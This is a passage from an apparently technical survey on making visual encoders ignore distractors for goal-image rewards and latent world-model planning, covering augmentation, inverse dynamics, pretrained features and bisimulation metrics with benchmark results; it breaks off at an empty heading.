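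*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) selects which objects in a video to keep without using a reward. A pretrained model divides each video into objects, and a linear model uses a small set of recordings with known actions to test which objects best predict the agent's actions. The next stage learns to imitate the recorded behaviour from the selected objects alone. On four tasks with video backgrounds, this raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.24, compared with 0.35 for training on clean videos. When the camera and colours also varied, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.15 with images masked to show only the selected objects, and to 0.22 with compact descriptions of those objects. A mask removes the background but leaves the robot's altered colour and the shifted viewpoint, which may explain the difference.

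Masks could be useful for goal-image rewards, because the same network could remove the background from the current image and the goal image before they are encoded. MaDi and DeGuV would need a task reward to train that network. Klepach and colleagues' method would need some labelled actions, and might discard a stationary target because it gives no information about the agent's actions.

### Augmentation in world models

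A world model must also predict correctly when it starts from an altered image. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trains for this directly. It applies weak augmentation to half of each training batch and both weak and strong augmentation to the other half. The model encodes the first frame and predicts several steps ahead, and training pulls the prediction at each step toward the latent of the weakly augmented true frame. A second loss term matches the weakly and strongly augmented versions of each frame, much as SODA does.

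Park and colleagues added this to TD-MPC2, a world model that plans with predicted rewards, and trained it only in clean scenes. Across seven kinds of change not seen in training, its mean score on DeepMind Control tasks rose from 599 to 778. On robot-arm tasks it rose from 40 to 132, while the best competing method scored 92. The technique also helped DreamerV3, a world model of a different design. Camera rotation remained difficult to handle.

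Dividing the batch proved important. Strongly augmenting every image gave 48% of the full method's score on two DeepMind Control tasks, while weakly augmenting every image gave 83%. On two robot-arm tasks, which had larger visual changes, strong augmentation did better, with 62% against 47% for weak. Strong augmentation seems to interfere with learning the dynamics, but without it the model can't handle large visual changes.

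### What remains unknown about latent distance

Almost all of these agents learned from the true reward, and the rest learned from recorded behaviour. The benchmarks therefore test encoders together with policies, and a good score doesn't show that latent distance is reliable. Suppose the latent is (x, b), where x is the object's position and b is the background. A critic trained with enough varied backgrounds can learn to use x and ignore b. Latent distance weights both equally, so it could be badly wrong even when the policy performs perfectly. In many of these agents, the true reward also trained the encoder, and a goal-image agent doesn't have that reward to learn from.

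Plots of the latents provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues placed each of 10 states from a balancing task against 40 unseen backgrounds. T2RD's latents formed tighter and better separated groups by state than those of SVEA or SGQN. In Park and colleagues' plots, VIGOR's predicted latents from clean and altered images overlapped closely. But these plots reduce many dimensions to two, which distorts distances. Even well-separated groups would not show whether a new background moves the latent less than the last small step toward a goal does.

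No published work appears to measure how much an unseen background changes the latent distance to a goal image when the encoder was trained on augmented images. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest with its "Augmentation-invariant Distance Metric". Its variational autoencoder receives augmented images and learns to reconstruct the originals and predict the next latent. The agent gets a bonus on top of the true reward when its latent is close enough to that of a frame from a successful demonstration.

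Zhao and colleagues compared distance measures in a maze where one position was four times as far from the agent as another. Pixel distance made the two almost equal, an ordinary autoencoder put them in the wrong order, and the new measure made the farther one about twice as far. They turned augmentation off for this comparison, and neither it nor their robot experiments tested an unseen background. The decoder also has to redraw the original image, including its real background, so training favours a latent that keeps that background. The bonus requires a distance no greater than the average between successive demonstration frames, so even a modest background mismatch could eliminate it.

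*Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also combines augmentation with a latent reward. To pretrain the encoder, it crops images, changes their brightness, and rewards an agent for moving closer to a goal latent. The goals are latents of recorded frames, some from the same trajectory and some from others, with random noise mixed in.

PA-SF, which uses latent distance as its reward, provides some direct evidence for randomising scenes, as it made smaller errors than Skew-Fit in new scenes. However, it replays the same actions in every training scene, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with a real robot, where small differences in contact can send an object somewhere else.

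## Keeping what the agent's actions change

Augmentation teaches an encoder to ignore the changes that a designer thought of. The agent's actions can provide a more general test of what is irrelevant. A robot's actions don't affect the lamp overhead, the people behind it or the pattern on the tablecloth. If the encoder is trained only to identify which action the agent took, its training doesn't encourage it to represent any of these things. The agent's actions are always known, so this approach needs no reward, labels or list of expected distractors.

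This idea is usually implemented as inverse dynamics, or action prediction. In the moving-dot experiment, it was the only method that located the dot under every kind and strength of background noise.

### Guessing which goal the agent was given

An early application to goal images did not predict actions at all. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, introduced DISCERN, which learns its reward through a guessing game:

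1. The agent receives a goal image from a store of its past observations and acts for a fixed number of steps.
2. A reward network receives the final image x, the goal image g and several decoys d from the same store. It has to pick out the goal.
3. Training maximises log [ exp βs(x, g) / ( exp βs(x, g) + Σ exp βs(x, d) ) ], where s is the cosine similarity between two latents and β is a constant.
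4. The agent's reward is s(x, g), or zero if the similarity is negative.

In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish. The submarine's final position helps identify the goal the agent was trying to reach, but the positions of the fish don't, because the agent can't steer them. Including the fish in the latent would only make the goal harder to identify. DISCERN learned to match the submarine's position in the goal image and ignore the fish. It reached a large fraction of the goals in both Seaquest and another game, Montezuma's Revenge. Agents rewarded by pixel distance, by distance in an autoencoder's latent or by an adversarially trained network did not reach goals reliably in either game.

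The reward reflects what the agent currently controls, so it can miss things the agent could learn to control. On a task with a pole hinged to a cart, DISCERN matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle. On another, it matched the pose of a robotic finger but not the free-spinning piece the finger pushes. This may be self-reinforcing. As long as the agent can't balance the pole, the pole's final angle carries no information about the goal, so the reward network learns to ignore it, and the agent then gets no reward for controlling it better.

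DISCERN could also be vulnerable to fixed distractors. In some of its training examples, a frame from the end of an episode replaces the original goal. If every episode had its own tablecloth, the network could recognise that frame by the cloth. The same shortcut undermines contrastive learning. Warde-Farley and colleagues did not test backgrounds that differed between episodes.

### The sensorimotor world model

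Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, applied inverse dynamics to latent planning. Their model, SMWM, uses LeWorldModel's encoder e and predictor p, but replaces SIGReg with a small network h that predicts the action from two successive latents:

L = E‖p(e(sₜ), aₜ) − e(sₜ₊₁)‖² + λ E‖h(e(sₜ), e(sₜ₊₁)) − aₜ‖²

The second term discourages collapse. If every image had the same latent, h could do no better than always output the average action, and its error would equal the variance of the actions. The error can be lower only if the latents contain some information about what the agent did.

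Encoding an object that moves at random raises the first term, as in any JEPA, without lowering the second. A tablecloth that never changes during an episode affects neither term, so encoding it brings no benefit in SMWM. In LeWorldModel, encoding the cloth can help satisfy SIGReg, but SMWM has no term that rewards variation for its own sake.

Ivashkov and colleagues tested this with dots on a white 64-by-64 canvas and a latent of 64 numbers. They counted the directions in which the latents varied appreciably. With a single dot that the actions moved horizontally and vertically, two directions carried nearly all the variation. They then tried four other arrangements:

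- Two dots with separate controls produced four significant directions.
- Two dots that always moved together produced two.
- One controlled dot and one that moved at random also produced two.
- Two separately controlled dots, a coupled pair and a random dot produced six.

In each case, the number matched the number of dimensions the agent controlled. The latents of the single dot also formed a nearly square grid when the dot's true positions did. Latent distance therefore followed real distance, although no term in the loss requires this.

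Another experiment used a triangle that moved and rotated, and varied only what the agent's actions controlled. When the actions controlled only the triangle's position and it rotated at random, a decoder trained afterwards on the latents drew a blurred blob in the right place. When the actions also controlled the rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way.

In planning tests without distractors, SMWM roughly matched a SIGReg-trained model on Two-Room, Reacher and Push-T, and beat it on OGBench-Cube by 84% to 59%. The weight λ needed tuning for each task and ranged from 0.1 on Two-Room to 30 on Push-T. The best value for Two-Room made the model collapse on Reacher.

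### Dividing the latent in two

SMWM's planner compares whole latents, so any distractor that remains in them still affects the cost. *CF-JEPA* divides LeWorldModel's 192 numbers into a controllable part c, with 128 numbers, and an uncontrollable part u, with 64. Its loss has four terms:

- **Forward prediction.** One predictor forecasts the next c from the current c and the action. Another forecasts the next u from the current u alone.
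- **Inverse dynamics.** A small network predicts the action from two successive values of c.
- **Adversarial prediction.** A second network tries to predict the action from two successive values of u, while the encoder learns to make it fail.
- **SIGReg.** As in LeWorldModel, this term spreads out the latents.

The planner then ignores u altogether. Its cost is

C = Σₖ ‖ĉₖ − c(g)‖

where ĉₖ is the predicted controllable part after k steps and c(g) is that of the goal image. Unlike LeWorldModel's cost, this sum includes every predicted step.

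The distractors in the tests were rectangles, each in one random colour, that slid along the edges of the 224-by-224-pixel image. They extended 49 pixels into the image, were 18 to 36 pixels wide and moved at a constant speed of 3 to 18 pixels per step. They never covered anything the task needed. Their smooth motion makes them predictable, so a JEPA is more likely to encode them than to encode flickering noise.

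The researchers trained every model with three random seeds on images containing rectangles. The table gives success rates with two rectangles and in clean scenes. The clean-scene figures for LeWorldModel and SMWM come from those models' own papers.

| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | LeWorldModel, 2 rectangles | SMWM, clean | SMWM, 2 rectangles | CF-JEPA, clean | CF-JEPA, 2 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
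| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Push-T | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| OGBench-Cube | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Two-Room | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Two small rectangles at the edge of the image ruined LeWorldModel's performance on Reacher and Push-T. Adding inverse dynamics prevented most of the damage. Splitting the latent made a clear difference only on Reacher.

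CF-JEPA's robustness comes with worse performance in clean scenes, where it trails LeWorldModel by 25 percentage points on Reacher and 18 on Push-T. It did better on Push-T with rectangles than without them. The paper's explanation is that SIGReg forces both parts of the latent to vary, and because clean Push-T has nothing uncontrollable to put in u, some useful information ends up there, where the planner never uses it. Probes support this explanation, as c contained more information about the block's position and angle when the training images included rectangles. The model trained with rectangles also scored 0.87 in clean scenes. The adversarial term may fail to keep the block out of u because an untouched block stays still, so its position reveals little about the action.

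### More rectangles

The gap between the two inverse-dynamics models widened as the researchers added rectangles.

| Task | Rectangles | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Push-T | 16 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Push-T | 32 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Push-T | 64 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Two-Room | 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Two-Room | 8 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Two-Room | 16 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Two-Room | 32 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

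With 16 rectangles on Push-T, SMWM collapsed completely for some training seeds and worked tolerably for others, so the standard deviation of its score was 0.36, as large as the mean. This is probably also why its score rose again with 32 rectangles. CF-JEPA did not collapse in any run.

The researchers measured collapse on Reacher with the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the latents really use. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, it is

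PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The ratio is 192 when variance is equal in 192 directions and 1 when all the variance is in one direction. With two rectangles, it fell from 48.2 to 2.2 for LeWorldModel, from 3.7 to 1.0 for SMWM and from 42.3 to 12.9 for CF-JEPA. A low ratio is not always bad, since SMWM's clean value of 3.7 is close to the four coordinates needed to represent two joint angles as points on circles. SIGReg keeps the other two models' ratios high whether or not the extra directions are useful. But a latent that varies in only one direction can't represent both of the arm's joints. Consistent with these ratios, decoders trained on the latents could redraw the arm from CF-JEPA's controllable part, but not from the latents of LeWorldModel or SMWM.

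These results do not show that the division itself is responsible. CF-JEPA also retains SIGReg, which SMWM lacks, and the comparison does not include a model with SIGReg, inverse dynamics and an undivided latent. SMWM can also collapse on Reacher without distractors. *No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026) trained a similar model on clean images with three seeds, and its success rates were 68%, 11.5% and 13.5%. Many action sequences bring the arm to similar poses, so the inverse model can do only slightly better than guessing the average action. Meanwhile, shrinking all the latents still reduces the forward error.

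To remedy this, they trained the inverse model to identify the true action among the N actions in the training batch. A constant encoder then has a loss of at least log N, the same as random guessing. With this change, all three Reacher runs succeeded in 64% to 70.5% of episodes. SMWM's score of 0.10 with rectangles may therefore reflect an instability that the rectangles made worse, and a more stable form of inverse dynamics might have worked without a divided latent.

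### A task that does not need the camera

On OGBench-Cube, SMWM didn't collapse even with 128 rectangles, which filled the edges of the image. It succeeded in 73% of episodes, and CF-JEPA in 70%. Covering the whole scene did not change success, and neither did moving the camera until the robot was out of view.

In this task, an action specifies how the gripper moves through space, and a separate solver computes the joint movements. The planner therefore doesn't need to get the arm's configuration from the current image and needs only a usable latent for the goal. As a result, distractors in the current image don't affect success, and a model fails only if its encoder has collapsed so far that the goal latent is meaningless.

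OGBench-Cube scores are therefore poor evidence that a model can track a robot in a cluttered scene, though they may show that it encodes goals well. SMWM's largest advantage over SIGReg was on this task, as was MotionJEPA's 78% against wood-grain backgrounds. The task is also easy to solve by accident. Boylan and Hokamp report that random actions succeed 48% of the time under the usual protocol, in which many episodes start close to the goal. LeWorldModel's 42% with two rectangles is thus no better than chance, although it is far higher than its 1% on Push-T. A success rate is much easier to interpret alongside the scores for random actions and for a covered camera.

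*CF-JEPA* therefore adds a test in which the planner commands the joints and has to see where the arm is. The arm starts out holding a cube and must bring it to a target position with 16 rectangles in view. When success meant getting within 6 cm, LeWorldModel scored 0.55, SMWM 0.79 and CF-JEPA 0.83. At 3 cm the scores were 0.36, 0.38 and 0.53, and at 2 cm they were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.35. CF-JEPA's advantage over SMWM was much larger at the two tighter thresholds, but its scores there varied by 0.12 to 0.14 between seeds, so the size of that advantage is uncertain with only three seeds.

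### Objects that move only on contact

Inverse dynamics favours features that reveal the action, and the robot's own body usually reveals it best. In Push-T, the dot's movement is enough to identify the action. The user cares about the block, which moves only when the dot touches it.

A linear probe recovered the block's orientation less accurately from SMWM's latents than from those of a SIGReg-trained model (R² of 0.66 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect). Boylan and Hokamp found the same weakness in both of their inverse-dynamics models, with R² of about 0.51 against 0.79. The contrastive model succeeded in 86.7% of Push-T episodes, compared with 93.2% for SIGReg.

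*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test called SLIM, in which a disc pushes small objects around an arena and rarely touches any of them. LeWorldModel succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials, and probes could not locate the objects or even the disc from its latent. Adding inverse dynamics while keeping SIGReg raised mean success to 35% and reduced the average error in locating an object from 168 pixels to 15 in a 512-pixel frame. Always guessing the average position would give an error of about 168 pixels.

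The latent represented the objects again, but planning with it still worked poorly. Most of the successes came from episodes in which the disc only had to reach a zone, where the success rate was 99%. The rate for straight pushes was 24%, hardly better than the 20% from always moving in whichever single direction worked best. For pushes that required steering, it was 16%, compared with 0% for the fixed direction and 100% for a scripted controller that knew the true positions.

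Strohm and colleagues confirmed that the action information was responsible. When they shuffled the actions so that the inverse model learned from the wrong ones, success fell to 0.2%. They also varied how much of the image changed with the actions. Doubling the objects' radius made no difference, because the disc still seldom moved them. Lighter objects and a larger, faster disc raised the share of the frame that changed at each step from 0.35% to 1.65%, and LeWorldModel's success rose to 53% without inverse dynamics. This fits *CF-JEPA*'s suggestion that Reacher is fragile because its thin arm covers few pixels.

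Surprisingly, inverse dynamics recovered the objects even though the disc alone is enough to infer the action. SIGReg may explain this, because it still rewards the encoder for filling the rest of the latent once the disc is represented, and objects that seldom move are easy to predict. But a tablecloth is just as easy to predict, so the same mechanism could bring fixed distractors back into the latent.

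SLIM also shows a limit of using controllability to decide what an encoder should keep. Most pushing scenes contain objects that the instruction doesn't mention, and the disc can push those too. An encoder that kept everything controllable would keep all of them, and a goal image would specify a position for each.

### Things the agent cannot move but needs to see

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, proved that inverse dynamics can discard information essential to a task. They considered an encoder that maximises

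I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ)

which is how much a later latent Zₜ₊ₖ reveals about the action Aₜ when the current latent Zₜ is known. A car's encoder can reach this maximum without representing the traffic light that the driver must respond to, because the car's movement already shows whether the driver braked. Requiring the latent to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't solve the problem, since two states can give the same reward now and still call for different actions.

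Rakelly and colleagues also studied a forward objective, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), which measures how well the current latent and action predict the next latent. They proved that latents that maximize it retain enough information for any reward function, but these latents also retain every predictable distractor. The guarantee does not extend to SMWM's forward term, because the objective requires the latents to vary widely as well as a small prediction error. Making the latents vary widely is closer to what SIGReg does.

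When an encoder omits what the agent can't change, the effect on a latent-distance reward depends on the goal image. Suppose the task is to put a fork beside a plate that the robot can't move. If the plate is still where it was in the goal image, the fork's position in that image is correct, and omitting the plate does no harm. If someone has since moved the plate, the reward still favors the fork's old position, and the latent contains no sign of the mismatch. Encoding the plate would make the mismatch detectable, but the distance alone would still not guide the fork to the plate's new position.

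Obstacles are different, because they change what the agent's actions do. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* counts an obstacle that blocks a robot arm as something the encoder should keep, even if the arm can't move it.

### Shadows and cameras that move with the robot

Some visual changes are irrelevant to the task even though the agent causes them. For example, a robot's shadow moves with its arm and helps to reveal the action, so inverse dynamics does not train the encoder to ignore the shadow. If the user photographed the goal under a different lamp, the shadow would fall elsewhere, and the same arm pose could get a different latent.

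A camera mounted on the robot's wrist creates a larger problem. Every action shifts the whole background across the image, and the direction of the shift reveals the action. The pattern on the tablecloth, which is useless for predicting actions when the camera is stationary, becomes one of the best predictors. DISCERN's agent, which saw a three-dimensional maze in first person, learned to match roughly where the walls and horizon appeared in the goal image, but not the position from which the image was taken.

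Camera motion that the agent doesn't cause is easier to ignore. In a simulated house, the camera tilted randomly up or down at every step, and the multi-step method's encoder discarded the tilt but kept the agent's location.

How people collect the data also matters. If a human operator pauses the robot whenever someone walks past, the passer-by helps to predict the action even though the robot doesn't control them. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder could capture such a distractor. The theory behind multi-step inverse models excludes this case by assuming that the actions in the data do not depend on the distractors. Random actions satisfy this assumption, but skilled operators' actions may not.

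### One step or many

An encoder trained with a one-step inverse model can also give the same latent to different states that the agent controls. Suppose an agent stands at one of six places around a ring, numbered 0 to 5, and at each step moves one place clockwise, one place anticlockwise or not at all. If the encoder outputs only the remainder when the place number is divided by 3, each of the three actions changes the remainder differently, so an inverse model can identify every action. But places 0 and 3 have the same latent, so if the goal is at place 3, an agent at place 0 is already at a latent distance of zero from it.

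AC-State, the method in *Guaranteed Discovery*, predicts the first action from images up to K steps apart. Its loss is

−log P(aₜ | e(sₜ), e(sₜ₊ₖ), k)

with k drawn at random from 1 to K. In the ring, an agent can reach the opposite side in three steps only if it moves in the same direction every time. An agent that is back where it started may have begun by standing still. Distinguishing the two outcomes therefore helps to predict the first action, and training now favours separate latents for them. AC-State also limits the encoder to as few distinct latents as possible, which removes anything that doesn't help to predict actions.

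The researchers tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and passing people. From six hours of data, AC-State identified all nine positions and ignored the distractions. A one-step model merged three positions, at the left, centre and right of the middle row. In a simulation with nine mazes side by side, each with its own agent, AC-State tracked the agent whose actions it received and ignored the other eight, which behaved the same way. Augmentation would struggle with that case because the distractors look exactly like the agent.

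Looking several steps ahead is still not always enough. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two loops that start from the same place. One passes through b and then c before returning, while the other passes only through d. The agent has a choice only at the shared starting place. No two places are more than three steps apart, so K = 3 should be enough according to the original theory. But a model can predict the first action at every horizon up to three steps without distinguishing c from d. The distinction first helps at four steps, when the agent can be at either place depending on which loop it took first.

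Levine and colleagues prove that if any finite horizon is long enough, then a horizon of 2D² + D is, where D is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. For nine positions in a three-by-three grid, D is 4 and the bound is 36 steps. If the agent can return to each state only at regular intervals, such as every second step, there may be no finite horizon that is long enough. Levine and colleagues prove that adding a model that predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action solves this problem. Action-bisimulation, which the next section covers, is another way to extend an inverse model beyond one step.

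SMWM already combines a forward model with inverse dynamics, but only over one step, and these proofs assume a finite number of states. SMWM's loss doesn't prevent an encoder from mapping distant positions to the same latent, as in the ring, though the dot experiments showed no sign of this. AC-State's latents are labels for separate states, and it plans by searching a graph of the transitions between them. The theory establishes which images should share a label, but it doesn't make the distance between two labels meaningful, so AC-State's guarantee does not extend to a latent-distance reward.

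## Pretrained features and the merging of equivalent states

An encoder trained by inverse dynamics learns only from the robot's own recordings, which may all show the same table in the same room. A pretrained vision network has already learned from photographs of many places. If it recognises a cup on any table, it should still recognise the cup on a new tablecloth, and nobody has to record the robot with different tablecloths.

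DINO-WM uses a frozen, pretrained DINOv2 encoder. Because the encoder doesn't change, its latents can't collapse or come to encode whatever background is easiest to predict. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) points out that designers can also swap one vision network for another.

However, a general-purpose network also has to represent backgrounds, because some users will need them. Its latent may represent the cup equally well on every table and still record which table the cup is on, so a different table would affect the latent distance. In driving tests in CARLA, irrelevant traffic changed DINO-WM's latent, which suggests that pretrained features do keep such details.

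### Push-T in new colours

In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (February 2026) trained DINO-WM on expert recordings of Push-T, then changed colours in the scene at test time. The success rate was 94% in the unchanged scene, 18% when the agent's colour changed and 10% when the background colour changed. Pretraining therefore seems to give almost no protection against such changes.

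In the same paper, success fell to 12% when Maes and colleagues left the scene unchanged but took the goals from recordings of a random policy. If the recoloured scenes also used such goals, the colour changes may have caused little of the drop in success there. The February paper does not specify which goals those scenes used.

In a fuller paper from May, Maes and colleagues state that all the altered scenes used random-policy recordings, and they add the success rates for the same recordings unaltered. DINO-WM's scores in the altered scenes are identical in the two papers, so the February scores almost certainly came from random-policy recordings too. The table gives some of the May results as percentages of successful episodes.

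| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Agent size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

The new background therefore lowered DINO-WM's success rate from 20% to 10%, rather than from 94%, and the new agent colour lowered it only from 20% to 18%. If each score comes from 50 episodes, as in the paper's main comparison of models, DINO-WM succeeded five times with the new background instead of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. DINO-WM already did so badly on these goals that the test can't show whether its features still work with a new background.

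The result is much clearer for the two models that learned their encoders from Push-T itself. Both fell from 50.8% to 6%. Although PLDM's training includes an inverse-dynamics term, it did no better than LeWorldModel. Inverse dynamics can teach an encoder to ignore backgrounds that vary in the recordings, but these recordings had only one background.

The specific background colour also matters. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on backgrounds from around the colour wheel. It still planned well on nearly white backgrounds, which resemble the original, and on green ones, but it planned poorly on strong reds, blues and purples. The ordinary scene contains a green T-shaped mark, so the encoder had at least seen green during training. In another test, they covered parts of the image with small squares. A few squares had little effect, but the models' success dropped quickly as the number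 grew.

A colour change lasts for the whole episode, so the start and goal images presumably both showed the new colour. These tests therefore do not cover cases where the two backgrounds differ.

### Merging states with the same future

Another approach treats a visual difference as irrelevant if it doesn't change the effect of any action. For example, a robot might stand in front of a red curtain in one image and a blue curtain in another. If every action has the same effect in both cases, the encoder can give both images the same latent.

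Computer scientists call such states bisimilar. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Exact equality is too strict for continuous images, so researchers use a graded version, the bisimulation metric:

d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ W(P(s), P(s′))

Here r is the expected reward under the agent's policy, P is the distribution of next states, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d as the distance between states, so the definition of d is recursive. If two states differ only in the curtain, their rewards and futures match, so d is zero no matter how many pixels the curtain covers.

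Training then adjusts the encoder until the distance between two latents matches d. This is attractive for goal-image rewards because it trains the distances directly. Reconstruction and latent prediction only train what the latent contains or predicts, which may not produce useful distances.

The formula needs a reward, and a goal can supply one. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give a reward of 1 when the next state is the goal and 0 otherwise. They compare pairs, each consisting of a state and a goal. Opening a red drawer and opening a blue one can then count as the same task. One encoder, φ, represents pairs, and another, ψ, represents single images. Training pushes them toward

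ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g) − φ(g, g)

The right side compares the unfinished task with the finished one, and the size of the left side is an ordinary latent distance between the current image and the goal image. If training succeeded perfectly, that latent distance would equal the bisimulation distance between being at s and already being at the goal. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also prove that the bisimulation distance is at least as large as the difference in expected future reward. A small latent distance would therefore guarantee that the agent's expected future reward was close to its value at the goal. They trained a policy on the latents rather than using the distance as a reward.

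The simulated robot arm had to move a drawer to a given position or, in a harder version, either move a drawer or press a button. Drawer colours and positions varied, up to four irrelevant objects lay nearby, and in some tests real videos played in the background. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Encoder | Drawer | Drawer, video | Button and drawer | Button and drawer, video |
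|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | 53.3 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 32.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | 46.3 | 26.1 | 52.2 | 11.5 |
| CC-RIG's autoencoder | 44.3 | 23.1 | 45.2 | 22.5 |
| CURL | 25.9 | 28.3 | 38.2 | 19.8 |

Bisimulation had no advantage on the button task without videos, but it performed best on both tasks when videos played. The success of CC-RIG's autoencoder fell by about half with the videos. This fits its design, which can separate out a background only if the background stays still. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues generated the test scenes in the same way as the training scenes, so the videos were not a change unseen in training.

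### Actions in place of rewards

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, remove the reward from the metric and put inverse dynamics in its place. They first train an encoder e₁ to predict the action from two successive images, with a penalty that keeps its latents small. A second encoder then learns distances that match

d(s, s′) = (1 − c) ‖e₁(s) − e₁(s′)‖ + c · E[ W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

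where E is an average over random actions a, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. They call this action-bisimulation.

The recursive term makes the encoder represent obstacles before the agent reaches them. A one-step inverse model needs to represent a wall only when the agent is right beside it, because the wall doesn't change what an action does from farther away. With the recursive term, a wall three steps away also affects the distance, because the agent could soon be next to it. Rudolph and colleagues tested this in a grid world by adding single obstacles and measuring how far the latent moved. The one-step encoder responded only to adjacent obstacles. The action-bisimulation encoder also responded to more distant ones, but not to obstacles outside a corridor that the agent couldn't leave.

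They also prove that the latent contains no information about anything that evolves independently of the agent and its actions. The proof assumes uniformly random actions and a one-step encoder that keeps as little as possible.

The test with distractors replaced the background of a PointMaze task with photographic video clips. The encoder learned from random actions in these scenes, and a policy then learned from the true reward while continuing to adjust the encoder. The videos slowed learning only slightly with action-bisimulation, but badly hurt agents that started from an autoencoder, CURL or no pretraining. A one-step inverse encoder had nearly the same final score on the maze task (−29.7 against −30.8 for action-bisimulation), so the main benefit of action-bisimulation was probably faster learning.

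Nearest neighbours are better evidence about latent distance than these policies are, because the reward helped to train the policies. In Rudolph and colleagues' examples, images that were close together in the action-bisimulation latent had the agent in a similar place with similar obstacles around it. The autoencoder grouped images with similar backgrounds. So did a multi-step inverse model, perhaps because successive video frames resemble each other. These are only a few examples, and the videos were present in training.

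Action-bisimulation accounts for more future steps than one-step inverse dynamics, but it doesn't correct every error of the one-step encoder. In the ring of six places, a one-step encoder may give opposite places, such as 0 and 3, the same latent. The first term of the metric is then zero for every opposite pair. Any action leads from one opposite pair to another, so the distance between opposite places is zero at every horizon. Opposite places do behave alike, but a goal image at place 3 specifies place 3, not place 0.

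### A filter on frozen features

Toso and colleagues combine pretrained features with bisimulation. A small network, the filter, reduces each of the 196 patches in DINOv2's latent from 384 numbers to 32, which makes the latent 12 times smaller than DINO-WM's. The predictor and planner work much as they do in DINO-WM, but on the filtered latents.

The filter and predictor learn together. Write w for a filtered latent, a for the action that followed it and p for the predictor, and let w′ and a′ come from another recorded moment. The loss is

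‖p(w, a) − w₊‖² + λ (‖w − w′‖ − γ‖p(w, a) − p(w′, a′)‖)²

where w₊ is the filtered latent of the true next image. The first term trains the prediction. The second makes the distance between two latents match γ times the distance between their predicted successors.

The loss has no reward term. Toso and colleagues argue that similar transitions are enough to identify equivalent states, and that a reward would tie the model to one task. They also trained a reward predictor alongside the model. The predictor's error soon fell almost to zero, and they concluded that rewards would have added little. But a reward that is easy to predict can still differ between states, and in the original metric that difference keeps the states apart.

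Without the reward term, every distance in the metric becomes zero. If D is the largest distance between any two states, the Wasserstein distance between two sets of futures can't exceed D. Every distance, including D, is then at most γD, and since γ is less than 1, D must be zero. Taken literally, the definition merges a ball at the goal with a ball at the other end of the maze. Rudolph and colleagues note similarly that their metric still converges when the one-step encoder maps every state to zero. Their inverse-dynamics term normally prevents this, but JEPA-Bisim has no such term. A filter that gave every image the same latent would make both parts of JEPA-Bisim's loss zero.

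### The guard against collapse

The filtered latents need an additional penalty to keep them apart. Toso and colleagues found the usual choice, VICReg, unsuitable because the filter could satisfy it by keeping background information that makes every coordinate vary enough.

They base this on a principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of latents varies most, then the next, and so on. For images of PointMaze, the first component of DINOv2's features mostly shows the background and the maze layout. The same happened with two other pretrained networks, SimDINOv2 and iBOT. Much of this is because the background covers many more patches than the ball. If moving the ball changes four patches, and a new floor colour changes 190 patches, each by the same amount, the floor contributes about 48 times as much to the squared distance.

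The modified penalty requires variation in every component except the first. Training starts with ordinary VICReg and switches to the modified penalty later, after 50 epochs in the paper's example. Toso and colleagues plotted the latents of images showing three maze states with three backgrounds. DINOv2's latents and the filtered latents under ordinary VICReg both separated by background along the first component. After 40 more epochs with the modified penalty, the latents for images of the same state were closer together.

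Together, the two penalties suggest how the filter could discard information. The bisimulation term constantly shrinks distances because it pushes each pair of latents to be slightly closer than their successors. The guard counteracts this in every direction except the first component, so the latent can shrink along that component. This could remove the background or something useful, depending on what the component represents.

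### Results with the filter

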